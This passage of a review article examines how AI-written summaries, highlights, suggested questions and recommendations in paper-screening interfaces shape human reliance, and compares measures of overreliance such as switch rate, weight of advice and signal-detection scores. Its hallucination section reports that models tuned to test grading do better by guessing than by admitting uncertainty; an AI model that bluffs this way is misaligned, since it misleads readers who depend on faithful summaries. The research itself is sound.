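# How interface design shapes reliance on AI-generated questions, summaries and highlights in reading and document screening

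## What document triage is and what it means to rely on AI text

Document triage is the quick sorting of documents by whether they deserve closer reading or action. A researcher might have 200 abstracts to screen in a four-hour afternoon, which leaves 72 seconds for each and no time to open a paper. The screen shows a short summary next to each title, highlights some sentences in the abstract, and displays a question below it that the researcher might want to ask about the paper. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to write more of it, wrote the summary and the question and chose which sentences to highlight. A suggestion is any question, summary, highlight or recommendation that a model generates and an interface shows to a reader.

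*HiPaper* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature-review system with a similar screen. It lists each paper's title, authors, venue and relevance score alongside two generated summaries, one of the background and one of the methodology, so that users can sort papers without opening them. One of the five computer scientists interviewed during the system's design had asked for "one or two highly condensed sentences" per paper. It remains an open question how such summaries affect researchers' judgement and their reading of the papers themselves.

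### Triage and screening

Bae, Marshall and colleagues, in *Patterns of Reading and Organizing Information in Document Triage*, describe triage as skimming documents to get a sense of them, evaluating their worth for the task at hand, and organising them for later use. Loizides and Buchanan (2010), in *Performing document triage on small screen devices. Part 1*, use a narrower definition that covers only rapid decisions about relevance. Under either definition, people often predict relevance from a title, a web address or a snippet, and some sort a whole pile this way without consulting the contents. Bae and colleagues wondered whether good metadata leads people to rely on it and read the actual documents less often. They were writing about titles and search snippets, but their question is more pressing for fluent summaries, which are far better substitutes for the documents.

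Screening is triage against stated criteria that ends in a decision to include or exclude each item. Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe a typical case in the methods section of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They began with 729 search results and kept only full, peer-reviewed papers. They used titles and abstracts to remove work without human subjects or a decision-making task. They then read the remaining full texts and removed papers that lacked the kind of measurement they were reviewing, which left 22 papers.

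Wrongly excluding a paper matters more in screening than in sorting papers for general interest. Someone reading for general interest can return later to a paper they dismissed. In screening, a wrong exclusion tends to stand because people have little reason to reopen an excluded paper, and the review's conclusions are then based on a set that is missing relevant work.

### Information foraging

The standard account of how people choose what to read comes from biology. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, took models of how animals choose food and replaced energy with useful information. In information foraging theory the quantity of interest is a rate:

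R = U / (T_s + T_h)

Here U is the net value gained, T_s is the time spent searching, and T_h is the time spent handling what the search finds. An item's profitability is its expected value divided by its handling time. The best "diet" takes items in order of profitability and stops when the next one would return less per minute than the average of those ranked above it. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which a reader should ignore if reading it is worth less than the alternatives, however much of it arrives. The model describes what a well-adapted reader would do. Pirolli and Card did not suppose that people calculate any of this, and real readers approximate it with limited information and patience.

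Readers cannot know a document's value before reading it, so they rely on information scent, the cues that indicate whether a link or passage is worth following. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, describe this as identifying value from "proximal cues", meaning what the reader can already see. These cues can be very sparse. Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, studied a browser that typically had four lines of text to convey the gist of 100,000 documents.

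An example with invented numbers shows how a quick summary affects the decision to open a paper. Suppose that opening a paper and reading enough to judge it takes six minutes, so a researcher can judge ten in an hour, and that the researcher's other options would yield three useful papers an hour. Opening a paper is then worthwhile if the abstract suggests at least a 30 per cent chance that it is useful. Suppose the researcher has ten papers, each with a 40 per cent chance, and four turn out to be useful. All ten are worth opening. Now suppose each paper also has a summary that takes half a minute to read and, when accurate, shows whether the paper is useful.

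| How the researcher handles the ten papers | Minutes | Useful papers kept | Useful papers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens all ten | 60 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Reads ten accurate summaries, opens the four that look useful | 29 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Does the same, but one bad summary hides a useful paper | 23 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Decides on accurate summaries alone, opens nothing | 5 | 4 | 48.0 |

Accurate summaries double the researcher's rate of finding useful papers, so a paper must now be more promising to be worth opening. While the supply of such papers lasts, six minutes spent reading a full text must yield as much as six minutes of the new routine, which requires about an 83 per cent chance that the paper is useful. A paper whose usefulness is still in doubt after the summary is therefore no longer worth opening, though it was before. Pirolli and Card draw on a theorem by the biologist Eric Charnov, which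 similarly implies that the richer the surroundings, the less time is worth spending in any one place.

The bad summary makes the researcher miss a quarter of the useful papers but barely lowers the rate, and the afternoon feels just as productive to the researcher. Missing those papers may be tolerable in casual triage, but it is a serious fault in screening, where the rate is the wrong thing to maximise. Deciding on summaries alone gives a very high rate by the same calculation, but only because the example assumes that the summaries are right.

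Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, propose that a generated summary of several search results acts as a "scent concentrator", packing cues from several records into one short text. Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026), in *Information Farming*, think foraging is becoming a less apt description of how people find information. They argue that people increasingly grow information by prompting a model instead of gathering it from scattered sources, so effort moves from travelling between sources to shaping text in one place, including "weeding" out its errors. Foraging theory still seems to fit triage better, since the researcher has to decide about particular papers that already exist. But Azzopardi and Roegiest identify a problem the older theory did not have to deal with, which is that a reader can treat a summary as a substitute for the source and stop there,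 whereas a snippet was mostly useful for deciding where to go next.

### How a model answers from a document, and how it goes wrong

Many reading tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A retriever converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on the same subject, and selects the passages closest to the question. A language model, called the generator, then uses the question and those passages to write an answer. Lewis and colleagues' system searched Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks, but a triage tool may search only a single paper. *Human-AI Mechanisms for Scholarly Knowledge Synthesis* (Fok, 2025) describes one such tool, Qlarify, which answers questions about an abstract by retrieving passages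 from the full text. It also provides an attribution, a link from the generated answer to the passage said to support it.

A generator given a passage can still draw on what it learned in training. When no retrieved passage held the answer to a question in one test set, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered correctly 11.8 per cent of the time, using its stored knowledge. This ability is useful for answering trivia but hazardous for summarising a paper, because the generator can write a sentence that has no basis in the paper, and nothing in the wording shows the reader where the sentence came from.

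The plausible falsehoods that models produce are usually called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them partly to grading. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model tuned to these tests does better by guessing. Their analysis also covers models that search and retrieve. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality errors, which contradict real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the supplied text. Its example of a faithfulness error is a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that it had approved one. Faithfulness matters most in triage, because the reader wants to know what is in a particular paper.

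Retrieval can fail before the writing starts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, lists passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact, documents that contradict each other, and material that the model overlooks because it is in the middle of a long input. Even when the passages are good, the generator may ignore them, distort them or overgeneralise from them, as *EvidentialRAG* (2026) notes. Overgeneralising is perhaps the most likely error in summaries of research, as when a finding about 14 doctoral students becomes a finding about researchers. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in retrieval systems generally, an answer faithful to its source passage may still be false if the passage is false.

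Telling a model to stick to the source does not remove the problem. Schott and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, summarise the top five results in a social-science search engine. Their prompt told it to avoid deductions and use only the records provided, but one summary mentioned "marriage transfers" where the record had only "marriage". This small addition would lead someone looking for work on dowries to open that record needlessly. Newer models are much stronger, but Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns how developers train and grade models in general, so a new release does not by itself refute it.

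### Trust, reliance and two biases

Trust is an attitude, a belief or feeling about how dependable a system is. Reliance is behaviour that follows the system's output, whatever the person believes about it. Raees and Papangelis stress the difference because a person can have one without the other. The researcher with 72 seconds per abstract may think the summaries are sloppy but sort by them anyway because there is no time to do anything else. A colleague may admire the same tool but still open every paper out of habit. The colleague would score higher on a trust questionnaire, but a log of their actions would show that the researcher relies on the tool far more.

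Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong or unhelpful. For example, a reader might classify a study as a randomised trial because the summary calls it one, even though the paper reports no randomisation. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right and would have helped. For example, a reader who assumes highlights are decorative might ignore one that marks the sample size and search the paper for it instead.

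Appropriate reliance means telling good output from bad and acting on the difference. Someone who accepts every summary from a highly accurate system will mostly be right, but Raees and Papangelis point out that this person is merely complying with the system. The same person would also accept every summary from a worse system. How often a reader agrees with the model is therefore a poor guide to appropriate reliance, and researchers use several competing formulas to measure it.

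Anchoring is the influence of the first information seen on later judgements. A reader who sees a relevance score of 85 before reading an abstract will tend to rate the paper higher than if the score had been 40. The anchor need not come from a computer; a supervisor's passing remark could have the same effect. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. For example, a tool marks a paper "exclude, no human participants", and the reader excludes it even after seeing that the abstract mentions 40 interviews. Raees and Papangelis name automation bias and complacency as sources of the belief that the system's judgement is better than one's own. They link underreliance to confidence in one's own ability and aversion to algorithms.

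The two biases probably need different remedies. Hiding the score until the reader has formed a view addresses anchoring fairly directly. A delay is less clearly helpful for someone who can already see the contrary evidence and defers to the tool anyway.

### What each kind of suggestion invites

A reader can accept, edit or ignore a suggested question. In Qlarify, clicking a phrase in the abstract opens a small menu of questions about it, and a later version lets the reader reword them before asking. A question is rarely false because it asserts very little, but the reader may ask only the suggested questions and miss the one that would have settled whether to keep the paper. The answer is generated text about the paper, so it can be wrong in all the ways a summary can.

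A reader can either trust a summary or check it against the source. Checking takes the time the summary was meant to save, but an attribution helps by making the relevant passage faster to find. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because there is no sentence to check.

A reader can follow a highlight or read past it. Fok prefers highlights to external summaries because they show the paper's own words, which carries less risk of distorting the meaning, and because a reader can recover from a bad highlight by reading the text around it. This seems right, but recovery depends on the reader actually looking at the surrounding text, and highlights are meant to let people skip some of it.

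Recommendations are the most direct of the four because they propose a decision, such as to include a paper, exclude it or read it first, which the reader then adopts or overrules. A relevance score like the one in HiPaper is a mild version that leaves the cut-off to the user. The reader needs a reason to overrule a firm "exclude", and may have to open the paper to find one.

These responses also differ in how easily an interface can record them. It can log when a reader clicks a question or a button that overrules a recommendation. This makes it easy to measure uptake, the share of times readers use a suggestion when one is offered. But a reader can believe a summary without clicking anything. Fok, who also built a highlighting tool called Scim, could log how often readers used its controls but had no data on when they looked at a highlight.

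## How overreliance and appropriate use are measured

Most researchers test whether a suggestion changed a reader's decision by asking for the decision twice, once without the suggestion and once with it. Even a complete log of clicks is not enough, because it cannot show what the reader would have decided without the suggestion.

### Judge, see the advice, judge again

Psychologists who study advice between people call the person who makes the decision the "judge" and the source of the advice the "advisor". In a judge-advisor experiment, the judge decides alone, sees the advice, and then decides again. For example, a reader might mark an abstract "include", see that the AI recommends "exclude", and then either switch or keep the first answer.

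Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, want readers to record an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Without it, a final answer that matches the AI's is ambiguous, because the advice may have persuaded the reader or the reader may already have thought the same. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an AI that talks someone into a mistake and a person who would have made the mistake anyway.

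The two-step design is now close to standard. Raees and Papangelis found a sequence of two or more steps in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Four used a concurrent design, in which the advice is on the screen from the start (some papers included both). Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer the concurrent design because people at work often make no separate decision before seeing the AI's advice, and because people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it. Their objection applies to triage tools, which usually put the summary next to the title. Participants in a two-step experiment may therefore read more carefully than the tool's eventual users.

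There is some evidence that people rely on AI differently when they first make their own prediction. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who predicted first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing which cases to follow it on.

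### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Three simple measures are in wide use:

Agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI / all decisions

Switch rate = first decisions changed to match the AI / first decisions that differed from the AI

Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The agreement rate is easy to measure because researchers do not need to record people's answers before showing them the AI's. But it treats agreement as reliance even when people would have given the same answer without the AI. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies. Agreement with the AI reached 81 per cent, but their index of the AI's influence on decisions did not exceed 0.27 in any study.

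Agreement is also a poor measure of how good the decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who accepts seven of its recommendations and rejects the other three. The person scores 100 per cent if the seven accepted are the right ones, but 40 per cent if they include all three wrong ones. Someone who accepts seven at random can expect 58 per cent. Some agreement is still necessary, though. By the same arithmetic, to have any chance of beating an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, a person must accept more than 80 per cent of its recommendations.

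The switch rate includes only cases where the reader and the AI first disagreed, so it excludes coincidental agreement. But it counts a switch from a wrong answer to a right one the same as the reverse.

Weight of advice measures how far a reader moves a numerical judgment toward the AI's. If a reader gives a paper a relevance score of 40, sees that the AI gave it 80, and settles on 60, the weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, or halfway. A value of 0 means the reader kept the original score, and 1 means the reader adopted the AI's. The measure doesn't show whether the change was correct. If the paper deserved a 30, the reader moved in the wrong direction but still gets a 0.5. The measure is also unreliable when the two initial scores are close. A reader who goes from 70 to 75 after seeing a 72 gets a weight of 2.5, and when the scores are identical the weight is undefined. Changes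 in confidence aren't captured either, so a reader who keeps the same score but feels surer of it gets a 0.

### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Schemmer and colleagues therefore use two shares, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

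The two measures leave out cases where the AI confirms the reader's first answer, because those cases can't show whether the reader relied on the AI or on themselves. Other papers, including *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), have also used both measures.

A hypothetical example shows how the shares relate to accuracy. A reader screens 100 abstracts, can only answer "include" or "exclude" for each, and keeps the first answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

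| Before the advice | Abstracts | What the reader does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader and AI both right | 58 | Keeps the answer | 58 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | Adopts the AI's answer on 11 | 11 |
| Only the reader right | 12 | Keeps the first answer on 9 | 9 |
| Neither right | 8 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 11/22, or 50 per cent, and relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 75 per cent. The advice raises the reader's accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, still below the AI's own 80 per cent. Accepting all the advice would also give the reader 80 per cent accuracy, with relative AI reliance of 100 per cent and relative self-reliance of 0. Accuracy would reach 92 per cent if the reader always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

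Always accepting the AI's advice would give higher accuracy than the reader in the table achieved, but this reader has some ability to tell good advice from bad. The reader switched to the AI's answer in 14 of the 34 disagreements and got four more abstracts right than if those 14 switches had been made at random, which would have left accuracy at about 74. This ability would matter more with a less accurate tool. If an update cut the AI's accuracy to 60, a reader who always accepted its advice would also fall to 60.

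Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a conventional text classifier, and half the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced its prediction. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 per cent, a result on the border of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 72 to 69 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the highlights reduced underreliance without simply making people more compliant. This conclusion is fair, but an experiment of this size could miss a modest loss of self-reliance.

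In other studies, the two shares moved in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommends an answer with one that plays devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, and the recommender did the opposite. *To rely or not to rely?* (2025) reports a similar problem with language-model advice. Its 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images, then answered again after seeing the advice in one of several modified forms. The modifications would have appeared successful if the study had measured only overreliance, which they reduced, but they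 generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

### Telling discrimination from leniency

When one share rises as the other falls, people may have become more or less willing to accept advice without getting better or worse at judging it. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise, provides separate measures of this willingness and of how well people judge the advice.

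The theory supposes that each piece of advice gives the reader an impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap. The reader sets a threshold and accepts whatever comes above it. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make. Leniency is how low the reader sets the threshold. If the impressions follow normal curves of equal width, discrimination is

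d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right answers the reader accepts and F is the share of wrong answers the reader accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

Suppose a cautious reader accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Then d′ = 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.53. For a lenient reader who accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 55 per cent of wrong ones, d′ = 1.64 − 0.13, or about 1.52. The two readers tell right answers from wrong ones almost equally well and differ only in where they set the threshold for accepting an answer. Someone measuring overreliance alone would conclude that the lenient reader is a much poorer judge of advice, because that reader accepts many more wrong answers.

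Which threshold is better depends on how accurate the AI is. For yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, the cautious reader is right 84 per cent of the time and the lenient reader 85 per cent. If the AI is right only half the time, the cautious reader is right 75 per cent of the time and the lenient reader 70 per cent. An interface that makes people more accepting of the AI's answers can therefore look helpful in a test with an accurate AI and harmful in a test with a poor one, even though it shifts the reader's threshold in the same way in both.

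*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) seems to be an example of this. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on people's willingness to follow the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell them apart. The explanations appear to have made people more willing to accept advice whether it was right or wrong, which improves decisions overall when most of the advice is right.

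If "accepting" only means giving the same final answer as the AI, d′ also reflects what the reader already knew. A reader in the 100-abstract example who never looked at the AI's answers would still match 58 of its 80 right answers and 8 of its 20 wrong ones, for a d′ of about 0.85. Counting only the cases where the reader and the AI initially disagreed avoids this, and gives the reader in the table a d′ of about 0.67. The formula also can't be used for anyone who accepts everything, because z of 100 per cent is infinite.

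F is also hard to measure precisely when a model makes few mistakes. If an AI is wrong on 5 of 100 abstracts, changing one decision on those five moves F by 20 percentage points. Researchers address this by including more errors in their tests, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but participants who see frequent mistakes may become warier than they would be with the real tool.

### Putting a price on each kind of error

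Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction but express it in payoffs, which are what the decision-maker gains or loses from each outcome. They object to defining appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, because a person can sensibly follow a usually reliable adviser who happens to be wrong. They also want to distinguish choices between nearly equal options, where picking the worse one reduces the expected payoff only slightly, from choices where one option was clearly better.

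Their reliance level is the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two initially disagree. They then compare the person's average payoff, B, with three reference points:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of always following the AI and always following one's own first answer.
- The benchmark, R, is what an ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the information on the screen.
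- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is what the ideal decision-maker would earn if obliged to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The gap between R and R₀ is the most that combining human and AI can add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong cases.

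In the 100-abstract example, assume each right decision earns one point and the ideal decision-maker always knows who is right. The baseline is then 80 and the benchmark 92. The reader followed the AI on 14 of 34 disagreements (41 per cent), while the ideal decision-maker would follow it on 22 (65 per cent), so by this definition the reader underrelies. An ideal decision-maker limited to 14 switches would use them all on abstracts where the AI was right and score 84. Reliance loss is therefore (92 − 84)/12, or 0.67, and discrimination loss is (84 − 78)/12, or 0.5. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the reader's score of 78 is below the baseline.

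A benchmark of 92 is optimistic, because an abstract does not always contain enough information to show who is right. Guo and colleagues face the same problem with real data, where every text is different. They calculate an upper bound by treating each case as fully knowable, as the example does, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases and learning the best response to each group.

The approach changed the interpretation of a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations did not improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that overreliance was the reason. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Telling participants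 to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, because they needed help recognising which answers were doubtful.

Another reanalysis, of Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from having their answers as well as the AI's. Such an experiment is poorly suited to testing whether an interface helps people and AI do better together. This problem will probably become more common because language models are now better than most people at many reading tasks.

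Payoffs suit screening because they can penalize a wrong exclusion more heavily than a wrong inclusion, which a reviewer can still correct at the next stage. The framework assumes that the person has formed their own answer, has looked at the AI's, and finally chooses one or the other. It does not obviously cover a reader who keeps half a summary and rewrites the rest.

### Clicks, time and edits

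Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that measures based on whether people accept or reject an answer do not fit language models well. A reader may believe one sentence of a summary and doubt the next, or reject a recommendation after accepting the argument for it. In a conversation, the reader's questions and the model's answers influence each other, so there is no clean "before" and "after".

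Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording what people do as they work. An interface can log whether a reader opens the cited source and asks follow-up questions. When people write with a model, researchers can compare two drafts by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other) or by meaning, sentence by sentence. They think that heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when conventional scores look fine. That seems right, since a reader who accepts ten correct summaries without checking them gets the same score as one who checks all ten.

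Each of these traces is ambiguous on its own. A reader may click a citation out of doubt or curiosity, and five minutes in the source may mean careful reading or an interruption. A reader who never opens the source may already know the paper, and one who leaves a summary unchanged may have checked it and found it correct. The traces are much more informative when the researcher has planted an error, because the researcher can then compare whether readers opened the source with whether they caught the error. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes doing this in workplaces, with exercises that test whether staff can spot mistakes in AI advice.

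Asking people how much they rely on a system is easier than observing their behaviour, but their answers only partly match what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so self-reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in that behaviour. People who reported more reliance also tended to use the AI's explanations somewhat more and the underlying evidence less. In the hotel-review experiment, the group that saw highlights corrected its mistakes more often than the group without them, but the two groups' average trust ratings were nearly the same, at 4.40 and 4.45 respectively on a seven-point scale.

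Self-reported trust can differ from reliance because people rate the system as a whole in a trust questionnaire, usually at the end, while their reliance varies from case to case with time pressure and confidence in their own answers. People may also not notice when they rely on the system. For example, a reader whose first impression of a paper came from a summary may sincerely report having judged the paper independently.

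### One reader, several scores

The field has not settled on a measure. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies chosen because they measured appropriate reliance objectively. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 8 underreliance and 8 agreement rates. Campagner and colleagues set out more than twenty formulas, including their own. One formula divides the distance between the advice and the final answer by the distance between the advice and the first answer, so it falls as weight of advice rises. Raees and Papangelis's appendix prints weight of advice upside down, with the change in the reader's answer in the denominator, so applying it as printed would give the highest scores to the readers who changed their answers least.

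Raees and Papangelis sort definitions of reliance into three views, under which the same event can have different names. For example, a reader might start out wrong and then adopt correct advice from the AI. This is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, and Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance. In the third view, which concerns how far technology dominates the person using it, it is "beneficial over-reliance". If the reader and the AI are both wrong from the start and the reader keeps their answer, this is overreliance in the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out.

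The choice of denominator matters just as much. These are the scores of the reader from the 100-abstract example under three definitions:

| How the score is calculated | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Out of all wrong advice, or all right advice | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 80 (14%) |
| Schemmer and colleagues: only where advice of that kind contradicted the first answer | 3 of 12 (25%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
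| Raees and Papangelis's appendix: out of all initial disagreements | 3 of 34 (9%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |

This reader looks gullible when the rate is calculated out of all advice, but stubborn under the other two definitions. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the definitions match, and a claim that an interface "halves overreliance" means little without the denominator.

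"Reliance" sometimes refers to an attitude rather than a behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a dashboard with a language-model chat interface for industrial tasks and measures "intended reliance", which is how willing participants said they were to use the system again. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) instead infers reliance from whether a user follows the AI's advice.

The samples also limit what can be concluded from the numbers. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used crowd workers or other novices, and that 7 used a simulated AI. Most of the studies also looked at isolated decisions, so they provide little evidence about a reviewer who has used the same tool for six months. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) warns that judging clinical decision aids by trust and reliance at all may be a "trap".

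### Suggestions that cannot be right or wrong

All of these formulas need a right answer. A recommendation to exclude a paper has one once somebody has read the paper against the criteria, and researchers can check the sentences of a summary against the source. But a suggested question such as "What were the limitations of this study?" is neither true nor false. Researchers could score whether a question contains a false assumption, as "Why did the treatment fail?" does if the treatment worked, but most poor questions contain none and are poor because they don't ask what the reader needed to know.

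Uptake alone does not show whether reliance is appropriate. A click on a suggested question in a tool like Qlarify shows only that the question appealed to the reader, perhaps because it was useful, or perhaps because it was there and took no effort. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines a related difficulty in personal and moral advice, where people choose among AI advisers and there may be no objectively correct answer. It notes earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Readers may likewise scrutinise a suggested question less when it fits their hunch about a paper.

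Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes when a model's outputs have no correct answer. They would say that people rely appropriately if they use the model and achieve their goal, overrely if they use it and fail, and underrely if they don't use it and fail when they could have succeeded only with it. Only the definition of underreliance includes a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so a reader who clicks a sensible question about a hopelessly unclear paper and then misjudges the paper would count as overreliant, even though no other question would have helped.

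For screening, the natural outcome to measure is the quality of the decision. Researchers could show suggested questions for some papers and withhold them for others at random, then compare the readers' decisions with those of experts who had read the papers in full. This measure is coarse, because many questions will not change a decision, and a reader can ask a pointless question and still decide correctly. The payoff approach of Guo and colleagues suggests a finer measure, valuing a question by how much its answer can be expected to improve the decision, so that a good question keeps its value even when the answer is unsurprising. If a paper has an even chance of being eligible, a question whose answer settles the matter raises the chance of a right decision from 50 to 100 per cent, while a question about future work probably leaves it at 50.

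Another possible standard is the number of inclusion criteria that a reader has neither asked about nor found answered in the abstract when they decide on a paper. Suppose a review accepts only randomised trials in adults that measured sleep. Working alone, a reader asks three questions, one for each criterion. With suggested questions on the screen, the reader clicks five, about the main finding, the limitations, the sample size, future work and whether the trial was randomised. Uptake is high and the reader has asked more questions, but none about the participants' age or sleep. The count would include each of these two criteria unless the abstract had already answered it.

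The method is easy to use when the criteria exist in advance. In open-ended triage, researchers would first have to ask readers to list what they want to know, much as the judge-advisor design first asks people for their own answer. This has the same drawback as that design, because writing the list may prompt readers to ask questions they would otherwise have forgotten. Some needs also arise only during reading, so a reader who departs from the list may have learned something.

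Researchers could also measure the range of questions by sorting them by topic and counting how many topics each reader covers. Range is more informative for a group than for one reader, because screening against three criteria may need only three questions, and a wide range can include many irrelevant ones. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people writing with a language model produced less varied ideas, even after they stopped using it. Suggested questions could have a similar effect. Each of twenty reviewers might cover more topics than before, but if they all cover the same topics, the whole team would miss a flaw that none of the suggestions addressed.

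## Which suggested questions readers take up, and how many they ask

### What people ask without suggestions

A reader who clicks a suggested question might have asked the same thing anyway, so it helps to know what people ask when a tool suggests nothing. *Understanding Questions that Arise When Working with Business Documents* (Jahanbakhsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2022) collected questions from Microsoft employees working on Word documents. In the first phase, an add-in interrupted 59 people at random moments to ask whether they had a question about the document. In the second, 41 people typed questions whenever they liked, and the researchers answered them with help from an early language model. The researchers gave no examples, to avoid priming people to ask a particular type of question. Four participants said afterwards that they would have liked some idea of what the tool was for.

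The two phases produced 272 entries. In 28 of them people had no question, and another four were impossible to classify. Of the other 240, 72 asked for information from outside the document, 61 were about how to do something in Word, 56 were about the document's content, 32 were about its history or properties, and 19 were about its style. Only 19 of the content questions were factual, meaning that a passage from the document could answer them, such as "How much morale money did everyone get in June?" Another 25 needed reasoning, such as working out whether the document contained any action items.

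About half of the 240 questions came from the documents' own authors, and many of the documents were still drafts, so the mix of questions would differ for published papers. But people who were only reading also asked more about outside information than about the documents' content. A researcher doing triage might want to know whether anyone has replicated a result, and a tool that searches only the paper can't answer that question or sensibly suggest it.

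For *Recursively Expandable Abstracts for Directed Information Retrieval over Scientific Papers* (2023), Fok, Chang and colleagues listened to seven researchers think aloud as each read three to five abstracts. The researchers' questions were closer to the text. They wanted to know what a term meant in that paper, what "three baselines" referred to, what a dense phrase meant, and why the authors had chosen their method. Fok and colleagues designed Qlarify, the tool for asking questions about abstracts, around these needs.

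### How Qlarify produces a question and an answer

Qlarify used two OpenAI models from November 2023, a version of GPT-4 for the suggestions and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo for the answers. It works in seven steps:

1. GPT-4 picks out short phrases in the abstract that are vague, dense or technical, such as "a new framework" or an unexplained acronym. Its instructions exclude phrases that the abstract already explains.
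2. The system tries to expand each phrase with information from the full paper and drops any phrase for which it finds no answer.
3. GPT-4 writes one question about each remaining phrase, and the screen underlines the phrase in blue.
4. The reader clicks an underlined phrase or selects any other text. A menu then offers three fixed questions, labelled Define, Expand and Why, and the one that GPT-4 wrote.
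5. A retriever finds the 12 passages closest to the chosen question. Each passage is three sentences long and overlaps with its neighbours, so the 12 together cover between 14 and 36 sentences of the paper.
6. GPT-3.5 Turbo uses these passages to write an answer of up to three sentences, called an expansion, which appears inside the abstract. The expansion has underlined phrases of its own, so the reader can ask about the answer as well.
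7. A button next to the expansion opens a paragraph of the paper as evidence, and from there the reader can open the full PDF.

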